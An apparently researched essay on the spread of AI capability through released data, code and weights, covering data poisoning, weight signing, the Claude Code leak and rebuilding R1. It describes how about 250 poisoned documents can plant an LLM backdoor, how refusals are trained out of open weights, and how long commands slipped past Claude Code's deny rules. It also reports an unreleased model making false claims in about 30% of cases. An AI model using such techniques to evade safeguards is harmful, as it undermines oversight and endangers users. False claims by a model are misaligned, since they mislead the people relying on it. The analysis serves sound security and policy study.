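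About 250 poisoned documents were enough to install the backdoor at every model size, while 100 didn't work reliably. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so an attacker didn't need to control a fixed percentage of the data, at least for this backdoor. The 250 documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

Would someone reading the corpus find them? If a corpus has *N* documents, 250 of them poisoned, and an auditor reads *n* at random, her chance of seeing at least one is approximately

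$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{250}{N}\right)^n$$

The largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens. If documents average 1,000 tokens, *N* is 260 million, and she would have to read about 3.1 million documents for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one. At a minute each, that is about 26 years of full-time work. She would also have to tell the poisoned document apart from the many broken pages in any large web crawl.

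Software can scan the whole corpus and would have a fair chance of finding this particular poison. A filter could flag text that no ordinary writer would produce, then look for an odd string that keeps appearing just before it. But an attacker who wants a model to write insecure code after a certain phrase can use programs that look like ordinary bad code, which is common on the web. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough for such a backdoor, or for a much larger model, but it does suggest that inspecting the corpus is a weak first line of defence.

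Public data is much more useful once an auditor has something specific to search for. If a backdoor scanner flags a possible trigger, she can search the corpus for it. Finding it in 250 documents, always followed by the same kind of text, would be strong evidence that the scanner had found a real trigger. She could also see which websites the documents came from and warn other developers who had used the corpus.

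An auditor needs to read the same documents that the model trained on. LAION published links to images, so whoever controlled a web address could change the image after an inspection. Publishing a hash of each item lets an auditor detect such a change, though the hash can't be used to recover the original.

An attacker inside the company could leave the poisoned documents out of the record. The 250 documents total about 420,000 tokens, less than one of the 18,000 batches in the GPT-2 run that Choi and colleagues used. The smaller of the two undeclared additions in their main test was nearly 60 times as large.

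### Signed files and altered copies

Most people who run an open-weight model will never examine its training data. Their more immediate question is whether the file they downloaded is the one the developer published. Other people copy, compress and repackage popular models, and Help Net Security covers research showing that altered copies can carry backdoors.

A cryptographic signature lets anyone check that downloaded weights are the ones the developer released. The developer computes a hash of every file in the release, puts the hashes in a list, and signs the list with a private key, a number that only the developer has. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, then recompute the hashes from the downloaded files. If someone has changed a single weight, the hash won't match. If they change the list as well, the signature check fails, because they can't produce a new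 signature without the private key. NVIDIA signs models in its own catalogue this way, and the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (2025) has proposed signing as a basis for trust between model makers and users.

The user must get the public key from a reliable source, since an impostor can sign a tampered model with their own key. A valid signature also doesn't show that the original model was sound. If a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned documents and signs the backdoored weights, the signature will be valid, as Jia Tan's signatures on the xz packages were.

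Microsoft and NVIDIA put signing near the start of their joint guidance, which Scovetta (2026) announced on 16 October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security, the guidance advises organisations to "establish provenance before behavior" because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is". It advises them to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

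That order makes sense because test results for one file don't carry over to a different file with the same name, and a user who checks only that a modified copy still works might not notice that its safeguards are weaker. Signatures also help auditors who search for backdoors by comparing a suspect model with its base model, since they can confirm that they have the developer's version of the base.

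But a signature shows only who published a model file, not what data and code produced it. A developer could also sign a statement about the data and code, which would make the statement harder to deny later but wouldn't make it true. The guidance doesn't treat provenance as a substitute for testing either. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that the guidance's list of risks now feeds into Model Risk Bench, a public set of behavioural tests and other tools that NVIDIA launched in December.

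Signing the most popular models would cover most downloads. Linåker and colleagues cite a finding that 1% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99% of downloads. The site has about two million models, so 1% is roughly 20,000. Many people want a modified version, though, such as one compressed to fit on a laptop. Legitimate changes alter a model's hashes just as tampering does, so users can't tell the two apart using the original signature. Whoever made the modified version would have to sign it, and users would have to decide whether to trust that signer.

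When a model has no signature, an auditor can still check whether it resembles a known model. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes a free program that estimates whether two models share an origin. It first compares their published specifications and, if those are inconclusive, compares their weights. One measure uses the distances between the numerical representations of different tokens, a pattern that is distinctive to each training run and survives fine-tuning. Comparing specifications seems less reliable, because the program treats models with identical specifications as related, even though someone could copy a design and train a new model from scratch.

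Such tools are useful because a model card may claim that a developer trained a model from scratch when it's a modified copy of someone else's. Cisco found that it could still detect links to an earlier model after another publisher had trained that model further and released it under a new name. If researchers discover a backdoor in the earlier model, its users can check which other models might have inherited it. To find out how the backdoor got into the earlier model, they would need its training data and records.

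## What spreads when code is published without weights

The training code and records that help an auditor trace a fault also help anyone who wants to build a similar model. How far they get depends on what else they have, because building a model from scratch takes more than software:

$$\text{cost} = \text{compute} + \text{data} + \text{skilled labour}$$

Published code mostly reduces the engineering work needed to train a model, because a team that downloads a working training program doesn't have to write one. Good code can also lower the cost of computing by using chips more efficiently. It does little to help a team obtain training data, beyond providing tools for cleaning it.

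### How other groups caught up with GPT-3

OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights or the training software. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study for Rethink Priorities finished in late 2022, Ben Cottier examined nine models, including GPT-3, to find out how other groups obtained similar models. Seven met his definition of "GPT-3-like", meaning a model of the same general design that took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train.

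Within seven months of GPT-3's publication, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, but it didn't announce Gopher for another year. Nobody released the weights of a model as good as GPT-3 until Meta's OPT-175B, 23 months after GPT-3, and researchers had to apply for them. OPT-175B was also the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 deliberately.

Cottier concluded that compute was the main barrier, followed by machine-learning and engineering expertise. Data was a smaller barrier. He estimated that the raw text for GPT-3 cost about $660,000, a small fraction of the cost of compute. Most of the ideas were already public.

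DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data but, in his view, didn't know that a model as large as GPT-3 would be worth the money. He guesses that GPT-3 sped up their work by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that made development faster or easier, followed by donated compute and then open-source training tools. The most important tool was Nvidia's Megatron-LM, first published in 2019, which splits a model across many chips and coordinates their work. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience all used it. A graduate student who had reproduced the earlier GPT-2 said that with this code and enough money, a high school student could do the same.

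EleutherAI tried to match GPT-3 using public software, a public dataset and free compute from the cloud company CoreWeave, but it didn't have enough money and couldn't get enough chips. It instead built GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Sid Black, one of the main developers, put the chance that the team had the skill to match GPT-3 at 40–50%. Cottier suspects that this is too high, because the team never had to deal with the problems that appear at the larger scale.

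| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Published code and papers may explain only part of the difference between the two columns. Nvidia's newer chips were up to six times as efficient as those OpenAI had used, which could account for most of the fall in the cost of the final run. Cottier attributes the easier engineering to published insights and software, but he doesn't measure how much each contributed. The figures are also rough, with his 90% interval for GPT-3's total compute cost running from $15 million to $130 million.

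### What the code saves

Cottier estimated that compute made up 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries for a typical GPT-3-like project. Salaries were therefore 13%. If compute's share is *c* and published code removes a fraction *h* of the labour, the saving as a share of this total is

$$h(1-c)$$

If engineers' labour is 13% of the total cost, published code that halves that labour saves 6.5% of the total, and code that did all of the engineers' work would save only 13%. Cottier's 90% interval for compute's share of the cost is 64% to 98%, which puts the saving from halving the labour between 1% and 18%.

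This calculation, which makes published code look almost irrelevant, counts wages but leaves out the time that code saves and the difficulty of hiring. A team that starts from working software might finish months earlier. Cottier thought that a core team needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of weights. Few people had any in 2020, so even a company with plenty of money might have been unable to hire them.

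Skilled people also save compute by avoiding failed runs and keeping the chips busy. Cottier estimated that copying GPT-3 with about $2 million of compute would take talent and hardware found only at the top three to seven laboratories. With about $10 million, roughly four people with two years' experience between them could do it, because the budget would allow for more mistakes. Published code that contains some of the experts' skill can also save compute. If a program gets a third more useful work out of each hour of chip time, the project needs 25% less chip time. If compute is 87% of the total cost, this saves about 22% of the total, more than three times the saving from halving the labour.

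The cost shares have since changed. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that research staff accounted for 29–49% of development costs for several leading models, including GPT-4. The estimate included company shares given to staff and treated hardware differently, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 13%. At those percentages, halving labour costs would save roughly 15–25% of the total. The total cost of developing a leading model has also grown, to hundreds of millions of dollars, and downloading training software would not make that affordable for a small group.

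Someone who wants GPT-3's abilities today can download the weights of a better model for free instead of training one. Training code now matters mostly to groups that want to build their own models and have the chips to do it. Developers have also written a lot of valuable software that helps already trained models do useful work.

### The Claude Code leak

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released half a million lines of source code for Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude models work on a programmer's files. The model runs on Anthropic's servers. The customer's computer runs the harness, a program that gives the model its instructions, carries out the commands the model generates, sends back the results and repeats until the task is finished. The harness also determines which commands need the user's permission.

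Anthropic normally distributes the harness in a compressed, hard-to-read form. On 31 March it included a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code to the original source. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain start-up, had posted the discovery on X by 4:23 a.m. Eastern time, according to VentureBeat's *Claude Code’s source code appears to have leaked*. Anyone could then download about 512,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files.

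Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that the leaked Claude Code files didn't contain the weights of any Claude model. Anthropic said they also contained no sensitive customer data or credentials, and blamed the leak on human error in packaging the release. An early version of Claude Code had leaked in a similar way in February 2025.

The code showed how Anthropic had solved practical problems that anyone building such a tool faces. According to *Inside Claude Code*, the harness has more than 40 tools, for tasks such as reading files and fetching web pages, each with its own permission check. To keep long projects manageable, the harness always loads a short index of its notes but opens the notes only when it needs them. When a conversation nears the model's context limit, the harness replaces older material with summaries.

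Readers also found unreleased features, including Kairos, which would let Claude keep working in the background. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* describes a feature meant to hinder distillation by adding fake tool definitions to the data a competitor might collect.

The files put the rate of false or exaggerated claims at around 30% for the eighth version of Capybara, an unreleased model, up from 16.7% for an earlier version. Nobody outside Anthropic could have tested the model. But the files didn't include the test behind these figures, so outsiders couldn't check what Anthropic had counted as a false claim.

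### Faults that outsiders reported

Phoenix Security, a company that sells security software, began analysing the code with AI models that evening. Its *Claude Code Critical vulnerability* says that the company started with about 100 possible faults, narrowed them to eight and confirmed three. All three could let an attacker run commands on a user's computer. Phoenix reported one to Anthropic at 21:13 UTC on the day of the leak. Anthropic replied less than eight hours later that the program was behaving as designed.

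Anthropic also dismissed another of the three, arguing that an attacker who could exploit it would already be able to run code on the victim's system. Phoenix disagreed and registered all three as vulnerabilities. Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* says they could still be exploited in a newer version on 3 April.

The US standards agency NIST keeps a public database of such reports. NIST's *CVE-2026-35022 Detail* covers one of them and lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 from the security company VulnCheck. The entry is labeled "Disputed", and NIST hasn't supplied a score of its own. Phoenix has a commercial interest in finding serious faults and Anthropic has one in not having them, so the high score does little to settle how serious the fault is.

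A second security company, Adversa AI, found that rules a user had set to block certain commands could fail when a command was unusually long, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak*. VPNCentral's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* reports that Anthropic has since shipped a fix.

Readable source evidently helped outsiders find these faults quickly, but they may not have needed the leak. Every customer already had the compressed Claude Code program, and a determined reader could work out parts of it, as with the Windows kernel. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that developers had partly reverse-engineered the program before the leak and that Anthropic had responded with a takedown notice.

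### Copies, a rewrite and fakes

After the Claude Code leak, Anthropic withdrew the release, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies on the code-sharing site GitHub. GitHub took down about 8,100 repositories in response to Anthropic's copyright notices. Many of these were legitimate copies of material that Anthropic had published on purpose. Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 copies (Jenkins, 2026, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*).

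A student, Sigrid Jin, and a collaborator, Yeachan Heo, used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to rewrite the core of Claude Code in a different programming language, Python, in a few hours. They published the result as Claw-Code, and more than 100,000 GitHub users bookmarked it. Jin called the first version a basic foundation and promised a more capable one, so it didn't replace all 512,000 lines of Claude Code. But it showed that someone who has seen a program's design can now reproduce part of it with little work.

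When Jenkins wrote at the end of April, Claw-Code was still online and no court had decided whether it infringed Anthropic's copyright. Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code, and US law doesn't give copyright to work made entirely by a machine, so it's uncertain how much of the code Anthropic can protect.

By 1 April, criminals were offering malware on GitHub disguised as the leaked code. One program stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and another let criminals send their internet traffic through the victim's computer. Trend Micro found 104 repositories with related names created within a week of the leak, and confirmed that two distributed malware.

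The people behind this malware didn't need Anthropic's source code. The leak gave them publicity to exploit but no new ability to write malware. They had been running the same scheme since February, using the names of more than 25 other products, and switched names when the leak made the news. Without the leak, some victims might have avoided the malware, but others might have fallen for a different fake.

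### What rivals could take from it

A competitor that copied Claude Code's harness still needed a model. It could pay to use Claude through Anthropic's service or connect the harness to its own model, which might be worse than Claude. SecurityWeek quotes Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium, who called the leaked material "an operational blueprint" and contrasted it with a leak of weights or training data.

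The value of the circulated Claude Code source depends on how much a harness contributes to the finished product. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven agents, including Claude Code. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines. Its developers report scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, in the same range as those of systems roughly a thousand times its size. Each system's developers reported their own scores, using different models at different times, so the comparison can't isolate the harness's contribution. But it does suggest that a good model can perform well with a very simple harness.

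The code around a model still affects its performance. Barbaste and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which an automated process started with a bare harness and kept revising it until it scored 71.9% on the same test. The improved harness also worked with other families of models. Most of the gain came from the tools, the memory and the software connecting them to the model. Changing the standing instructions alone didn't help. A rival could therefore learn from Anthropic's tools and memory system, although Lin and colleagues' process found improvements without seeing Anthropic's code.

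Rivals also already had coding agents of their own, and OpenAI, Google and Mistral publish the source code of theirs. Some imitation of Claude Code is easy to see in that code. OpenAI's Codex uses the same names for hooks, which are points where users can attach their own programs, and it can import a user's Claude Code sessions. But Anthropic documents its hooks for customers, so a competitor could have copied the names without the leak.

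Axios called the leak a "free engineering education" but considered the list of unreleased features the real news. Cottier's account of GPT-3 gives some reason to agree. Google and DeepMind had the means to build such a model and mainly lacked the knowledge that it would be worth building. Similarly, a well-staffed competitor could probably write a background agent itself, but would benefit from knowing that Anthropic thought one worth the effort. No one has measured how much time the leak saved competitors.

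### Rebuilding AlphaFold 3 from a description

A written description can sometimes give other developers most of what they would get from published code. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules. The companies' May 2024 paper in *Nature* came with pseudocode, a step-by-step description of the calculations written for people instead of computers. They didn't publish the model's code or weights, but they offered a free web service with a daily limit. After scientists complained, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months.

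Google DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 3 in November 2024. By then, other groups had built similar models, including HelixFold3 from the Chinese company Baidu and Chai-1 from the American start-up Chai Discovery. Chai Discovery reported a success rate of 77% on a test of predicting how small molecules bind to proteins, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. Withholding the code therefore didn't keep others from getting close, although one self-reported score isn't enough to establish that the two models are equal in general.

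The conditions were unusually favourable. The most important training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that scientists have determined by experiment. Training took hundreds of chips rather than tens of thousands. The groups could also build on DeepMind's code for running AlphaFold 2, published in 2021, and on public training code that academics had since written for it.

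In November, DeepMind released the code for running AlphaFold 3 but gave the weights only to academics who applied, and only for non-commercial use. A drug company could read exactly how the program worked but would still have had to train a model or use someone else's.

GPT-3's paper was also public, but it took far longer for anyone else to release a model as capable. The paper described roughly what to build, but readers still needed millions of dollars for compute and people who knew how to run the training. Publishing a method spreads a capability quickly when readers already have nearly everything else they need.

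### Repeating R1's training

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through problems step by step. The company described the training method in a paper but didn't publish the training code or data.

The central step is fairly simple. A program gives the model a problem with an answer that software can check, such as a sum, and has it write several attempts. It gives each attempt a score *r*, then compares that score with the others:

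$$A = \frac{r - \bar r}{s}$$

Here *r̄* is the average score for that problem and *s* is the standard deviation. If right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and one attempt in four is right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right attempt gets *A* = 1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. The program then adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely.

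Within days, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had used this approach to teach a model with 3 billion weights to play Countdown, a number game. They spent less than $30 on compute. Hugging Face started a public project, Open-R1, to recreate the missing code and data.

These early attempts showed that the idea worked on a small scale, which is much easier than matching R1. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried something harder by applying the basic method to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model that DeepSeek had used in one of its own experiments. DeepSeek had reported a score of 47% on a difficult mathematics exam, while the team's first version scored 30%.

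The team reached 50% after several changes, one of which raised the score from 42%. For that change, the team replaced problems that the model always got right or always got wrong with problems it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The model learned nothing from the original problems because every attempt scored the same as the average.

The first gap, of 17 percentage points, gives some idea of how much a written method can leave out, though part of it may come from the team not having DeepSeek's data. The team published its own code and data and explained each change, so the next group could start from 50%. A newcomer who runs the published code also gets the small decisions that a paper may accidentally leave out.

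The groups that quickly imitated R1 all started from weights someone else had published. DeepSeek later said the compute for R1's additional training cost $294,000, while the compute for the underlying model's final training run cost more than $5 million. If nobody had published a capable base model, far fewer people could have tried the method. R1's quick imitation is therefore poor evidence of what people can do with a written method alone.

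### Private techniques and experiments

If published code and papers contained everything important, developers with the same number of chips would produce equally good models. To test this, the economists Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson studied 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. In 2026 they estimated how much training compute, general progress over time, and the particular developer each contributed to differences in performance.

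Compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance among the strongest models. Among weaker ones, some developers regularly got the same performance from less compute, which suggests that they had techniques or skills that others lacked. But the researchers also found that efficiency varied more than 40-fold between models from the same company, so companies evidently don't apply what they know equally well to every model.

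Know-how may be worth more than 10–20% of a leading company's advantage, despite the result for the strongest models. Companies that can afford the largest training runs also tend to employ people who can keep those runs from failing, so a statistical comparison may attribute some of the effect of their skill to compute. The comparison also counts the compute used to train each model but leaves out earlier experiments.

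Those experiments are expensive. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments and other work rather than the final training runs of the models it released. Much of a laboratory's private know-how comes from such trials, including the failures, which it rarely publishes. Other groups can skip some of these trials if they can read in a published method what worked. The method helps them less if they use a new combination of chips, data and model size, because they may have to find out again which settings work.

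Meta had to do a lot of this work for OPT-175B, even though it could follow GPT-3's paper and build on Megatron-LM. Cottier estimates that Meta spent $1.7 million on compute for the final run and more than $4 million on everything before it, a ratio of about two and a half to one. For OpenAI, which had no such model to copy, the ratio was about three to one.

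## What spreads when weights are published

The groups that imitated R1 could start from weights someone else had already paid to train. People who only want to use a model save even more, because they don't need training data, training chips or engineers who can keep a large training run from failing.

People who download a model's weights don't learn how to repeat its training. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026 but kept the training data private. NVIDIA (2026), which also offers the model, lists the size of the dataset and the methods of collecting and labelling it as undisclosed. A company that downloads Kimi K3 would still need its own data, chips and experienced staff to train a successor.

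Even to use the model, an organization that obtains the weights needs suitable hardware and people who can set up the model. It may also need a harness that lets the model take actions, and it may need to fine-tune the model for its own purposes.

### Fitting Kimi K3 into memory

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. To run it at a useful speed, an operator normally keeps all of them in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the multiplying. A byte is eight bits, so *N* weights stored at *b* bits each take up

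$$\frac{N \times b}{8}\ \text{bytes}$$

At 4 bits each, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory, so storing the weights alone would require at least 10 of them. At 8 bits each, the weights would take up 2.8 terabytes and require 20.

*moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) lists the published files at 1.56 terabytes, which raises the minimum to 12 accelerators. The files are larger than the simple calculation suggests partly because the 4-bit format stores scaling factors along with the weights.

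The accelerators also need memory for conversations in progress, and they usually come in machines of eight. One user reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page that they had run the model on two such machines, with 16 H200s in total. Each accelerator held about 103 gigabytes of weights and had 8 gigabytes set aside for conversations. That was enough for about 309,000 tokens across all users at once, although the model can handle a million tokens in a single conversation.

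Kimi K3 needs much less computing per token than its size suggests. It is a mixture-of-experts model: nearly every layer contains many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model uses 16 of 896 experts and 104 billion weights per token, less than 4% of the total. This doesn't reduce the memory required, because the next token may use different experts.

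Newer accelerators have more memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends running the model on eight Nvidia B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by the hosting company Umans, reports that a machine with eight of Nvidia's earlier B200s has slightly too little memory, with 1,536 gigabytes for weights that take up about 1,560.

People can also rent older accelerators. The cloud company Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 Nvidia H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. The weights would have fit on 20, but the software has to divide the model evenly among the accelerators, and Hyperstack found that the model ran only with all 32. At a discount rate for spare machines, renting them cost $64 an hour, or about $320 for an afternoon and $46,000 for a month. Few individuals would pay that much each month, but it is tiny compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

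### Skill and software

The user with 16 H200s first tried vLLM, one of the two main free programs for serving the model. A fault apparently made it load a large part of the model onto every accelerator instead of dividing it among them, and doubling the number of accelerators barely helped. The user then switched to the other program, SGLang, and the model started in 13 minutes once a network setting and a temporary-file setting had been corrected. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) now lists a set-up with two H200 machines as verified, but rates running the model as "hard".

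This takes skill, but much less than training a model, and other people had already done the hardest part. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes how much of SGLang its developers had to adapt. Most language models keep a growing record of the conversation, which serving software can save and reuse. In 69 of its 93 layers, Kimi K3 instead keeps a fixed-size summary and overwrites it at every token, so the developers had to find new ways to save and restore it. They worked with Moonshot and Nvidia and published the result on the day Moonshot released the weights.

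They also increased the model's speed for a single user from 44 to 112 tokens per second over fifteen rounds of improvements. Adding a small model that predicts the next few tokens, which Kimi K3 then checks all at once, raised the speed to 423. The user with the older H200s got only 17 tokens per second for one request, or 147 in total when handling 54 requests at once. Slow answers would annoy a customer, but they may not matter to someone who can leave the model running overnight.

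Serving code is much more valuable when the weights are public. Once Moonshot had published Kimi K3, SGLang's code provided much of the know-how needed to run it. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, Moonshot also published some of its own software, including tools for running many AI agents.

The harness seems to be an even smaller obstacle. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, a programming test, with the company's own harness. On the test's official leaderboard, it scored 67.3 with Mini-SWE-Agent, the harness of about 100 lines that Barbaste and colleagues studied. On Moonshot's private programming test, the model did slightly better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with Moonshot's harness. Someone who downloads the weights can therefore get nearly all of the model's measured programming ability with a free harness,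 although other kinds of work may need more specialised software.

Fine-tuning a model of this size is also possible with free tools. LMSYS used one called Miles to train Kimi K3 on mathematics, adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In a 12-hour run, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 43.3% to 76.7%, or from 13 to 23 correct answers out of 30. The starting score is oddly low for a model that does so well on other hard tests, possibly because the test limited how long it could reason. The run is better evidence that the training software works than that outsiders can make Kimi K3 much more capable in half a day.

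### Models for one graphics card

A model with 32 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes when each weight is stored in 4 bits. That fits on one Nvidia RTX 5090, a video game graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI estimates that anyone with such a card, which it prices at under $2,500, can run models that match the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

OpenAI's closed model o1, released in December 2024, scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. In July 2025 the South Korean company LG released EXAONE 4.0, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, which scored 74%. By this measure, it took about seven months for a model that can run on a gaming card to reach roughly o1's level of performance.

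Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the delay for real work may be somewhat longer. For instance, a small model can store fewer obscure facts, and a multiple-choice test may not show how many it lacks. The estimate is also fairly old. Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson published it in August 2025, and it is the latest one for consumer hardware in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collection.

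*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that fits in the 128 gigabytes of memory on a top-end MacBook Pro. On an index that combines several tests, the best score rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, with no increase in the laptop's memory. These scores don't support the article's claim that intelligence doubled every 10.7 months, because a model that scores 40 isn't twice as intelligent as one that scores 20. The 2026 model fits only after heavy compression, mostly to about 2 bits per weight, which can make a model worse. Still, the comparison shows that people keep gaining access to better models without buying new hardware.

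Small models, unlike ones the size of Kimi K3, can run on a gaming card. Someone who runs a model this way doesn't need a cloud account, so no provider can notice what they are doing or cut them off.

### Renting a model by the token

Most people who want to use Kimi K3 can avoid the hardware problem by using a hosting company, which runs the model on its own accelerators and charges customers for each token they send and receive. On release day, OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services, offered Kimi K3 from seven providers. Willison found that most charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the same as Moonshot.

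Moonshot helped some of these companies. Baseten, for example, received the weights early so it could prepare. Umans offered the model on the first day without any deal, using the public weights and the new versions of vLLM and SGLang.

The licence requires a company with revenue above $20 million over 12 months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before hosting the model commercially. This requirement may restrain an established business that Moonshot can sue, but it won't stop someone who runs the model in secret.

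The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared prices while testing whether models could attack simulated computer networks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost roughly:

| Model | Weights | Price of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Closed | $85 each |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $46 (estimate) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $1.19 |

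These prices are for unequal work, since GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 on the main simulated network and V4-Pro did worse. AISI therefore also compared the cost of shorter tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI based its figures on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

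At these prices, hardware costs hardly limit an ordinary user. Someone with $100 could pay for one run with Opus 4.6 or more than 80 with V4-Pro, and the extra runs matter for any task where repeated attempts help.

A hosted open-weight model is easier to control than a downloaded one, because the host can keep records, block requests and close accounts. But the host, not the developer, decides whether to do these things, and a customer rejected by one host can try another or rent accelerators and run the model directly.

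### Derived models and download counts

People who receive weights can also change them and publish the result. Some changes only make a model easier to run. For example, NVIDIA has converted Kimi K3 to its own 4-bit format and published that version on Hugging Face.

Other changes make the model more capable. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in September 2024, scored 47% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data. Four months later, DeepSeek released a version of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model that it had trained on R1's outputs. This version scored 62% and needs about the same hardware. Publishing the weights therefore also gave other developers a starting point for a better model, whose abilities Alibaba could not have measured beforehand.

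Companies also build products on open weights, often without giving many details. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) say that Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial tool that searches the web and writes reports, appears to be a version of DeepSeek's R1, but they had to rely on press coverage and public statements. If a company doesn't disclose which model it uses, its customers may be using an open-weight model without knowing it.

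Reuse is usually measured by downloads, such as gpt-oss-120b's 3 million a month, but this number doesn't show how many people use a model. A company's servers may download a new copy whenever they start, adding thousands of downloads for one customer, while a hosting company may download the weights once and serve a million people. Hugging Face's count also excludes copies shared between colleagues or downloaded from other websites, and downloads of a derived model don't count towards the original.

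The number also doesn't show whether people could run the model or what they did with it. Casper and colleagues consider this lack of information a serious problem because it makes the risks and benefits of a release hard to weigh, even afterwards. A closed developer has much better records, since every request passes through its own service.

### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that anyone who holds a model's weights can remove the safeguards its developer trained into it, and that people have published hundreds of copies of gpt-oss altered in this way. A developer that tests only whether its model refuses dangerous requests therefore learns little about what people can do with the weights.

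OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 for further safety tests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They used OpenAI's best methods to simulate an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who couldn't train such a model from scratch.

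The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests, without reducing its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it on relevant problems with access to web search. For hacking, they trained it on exercises from security competitions and tested it on harder competition problems and simulated networks. They didn't release any of these versions.

The researchers compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking) and a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which it considers a model a significant new danger. In biology, a "High" model would give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

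The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall. It beat o3 by one point on OpenAI's test of practical laboratory knowledge but did worse on the company's other biology tests. On tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web access. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities available from open weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group agreed that the model hadn't reached "High" in either field.

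This is a much better test than counting refusals because it starts from what an attacker would do. The comparison with other open-weight models probably makes gpt-oss look worse, because the researchers didn't give those models the same harmful training. An attacker might have got more out of them than their scores suggest.

A bigger problem is that the result describes what one team could do in the summer of 2025. The weights will still be available when training methods are better and computing is cheaper, and attackers will have tools that didn't exist when OpenAI ran its tests.

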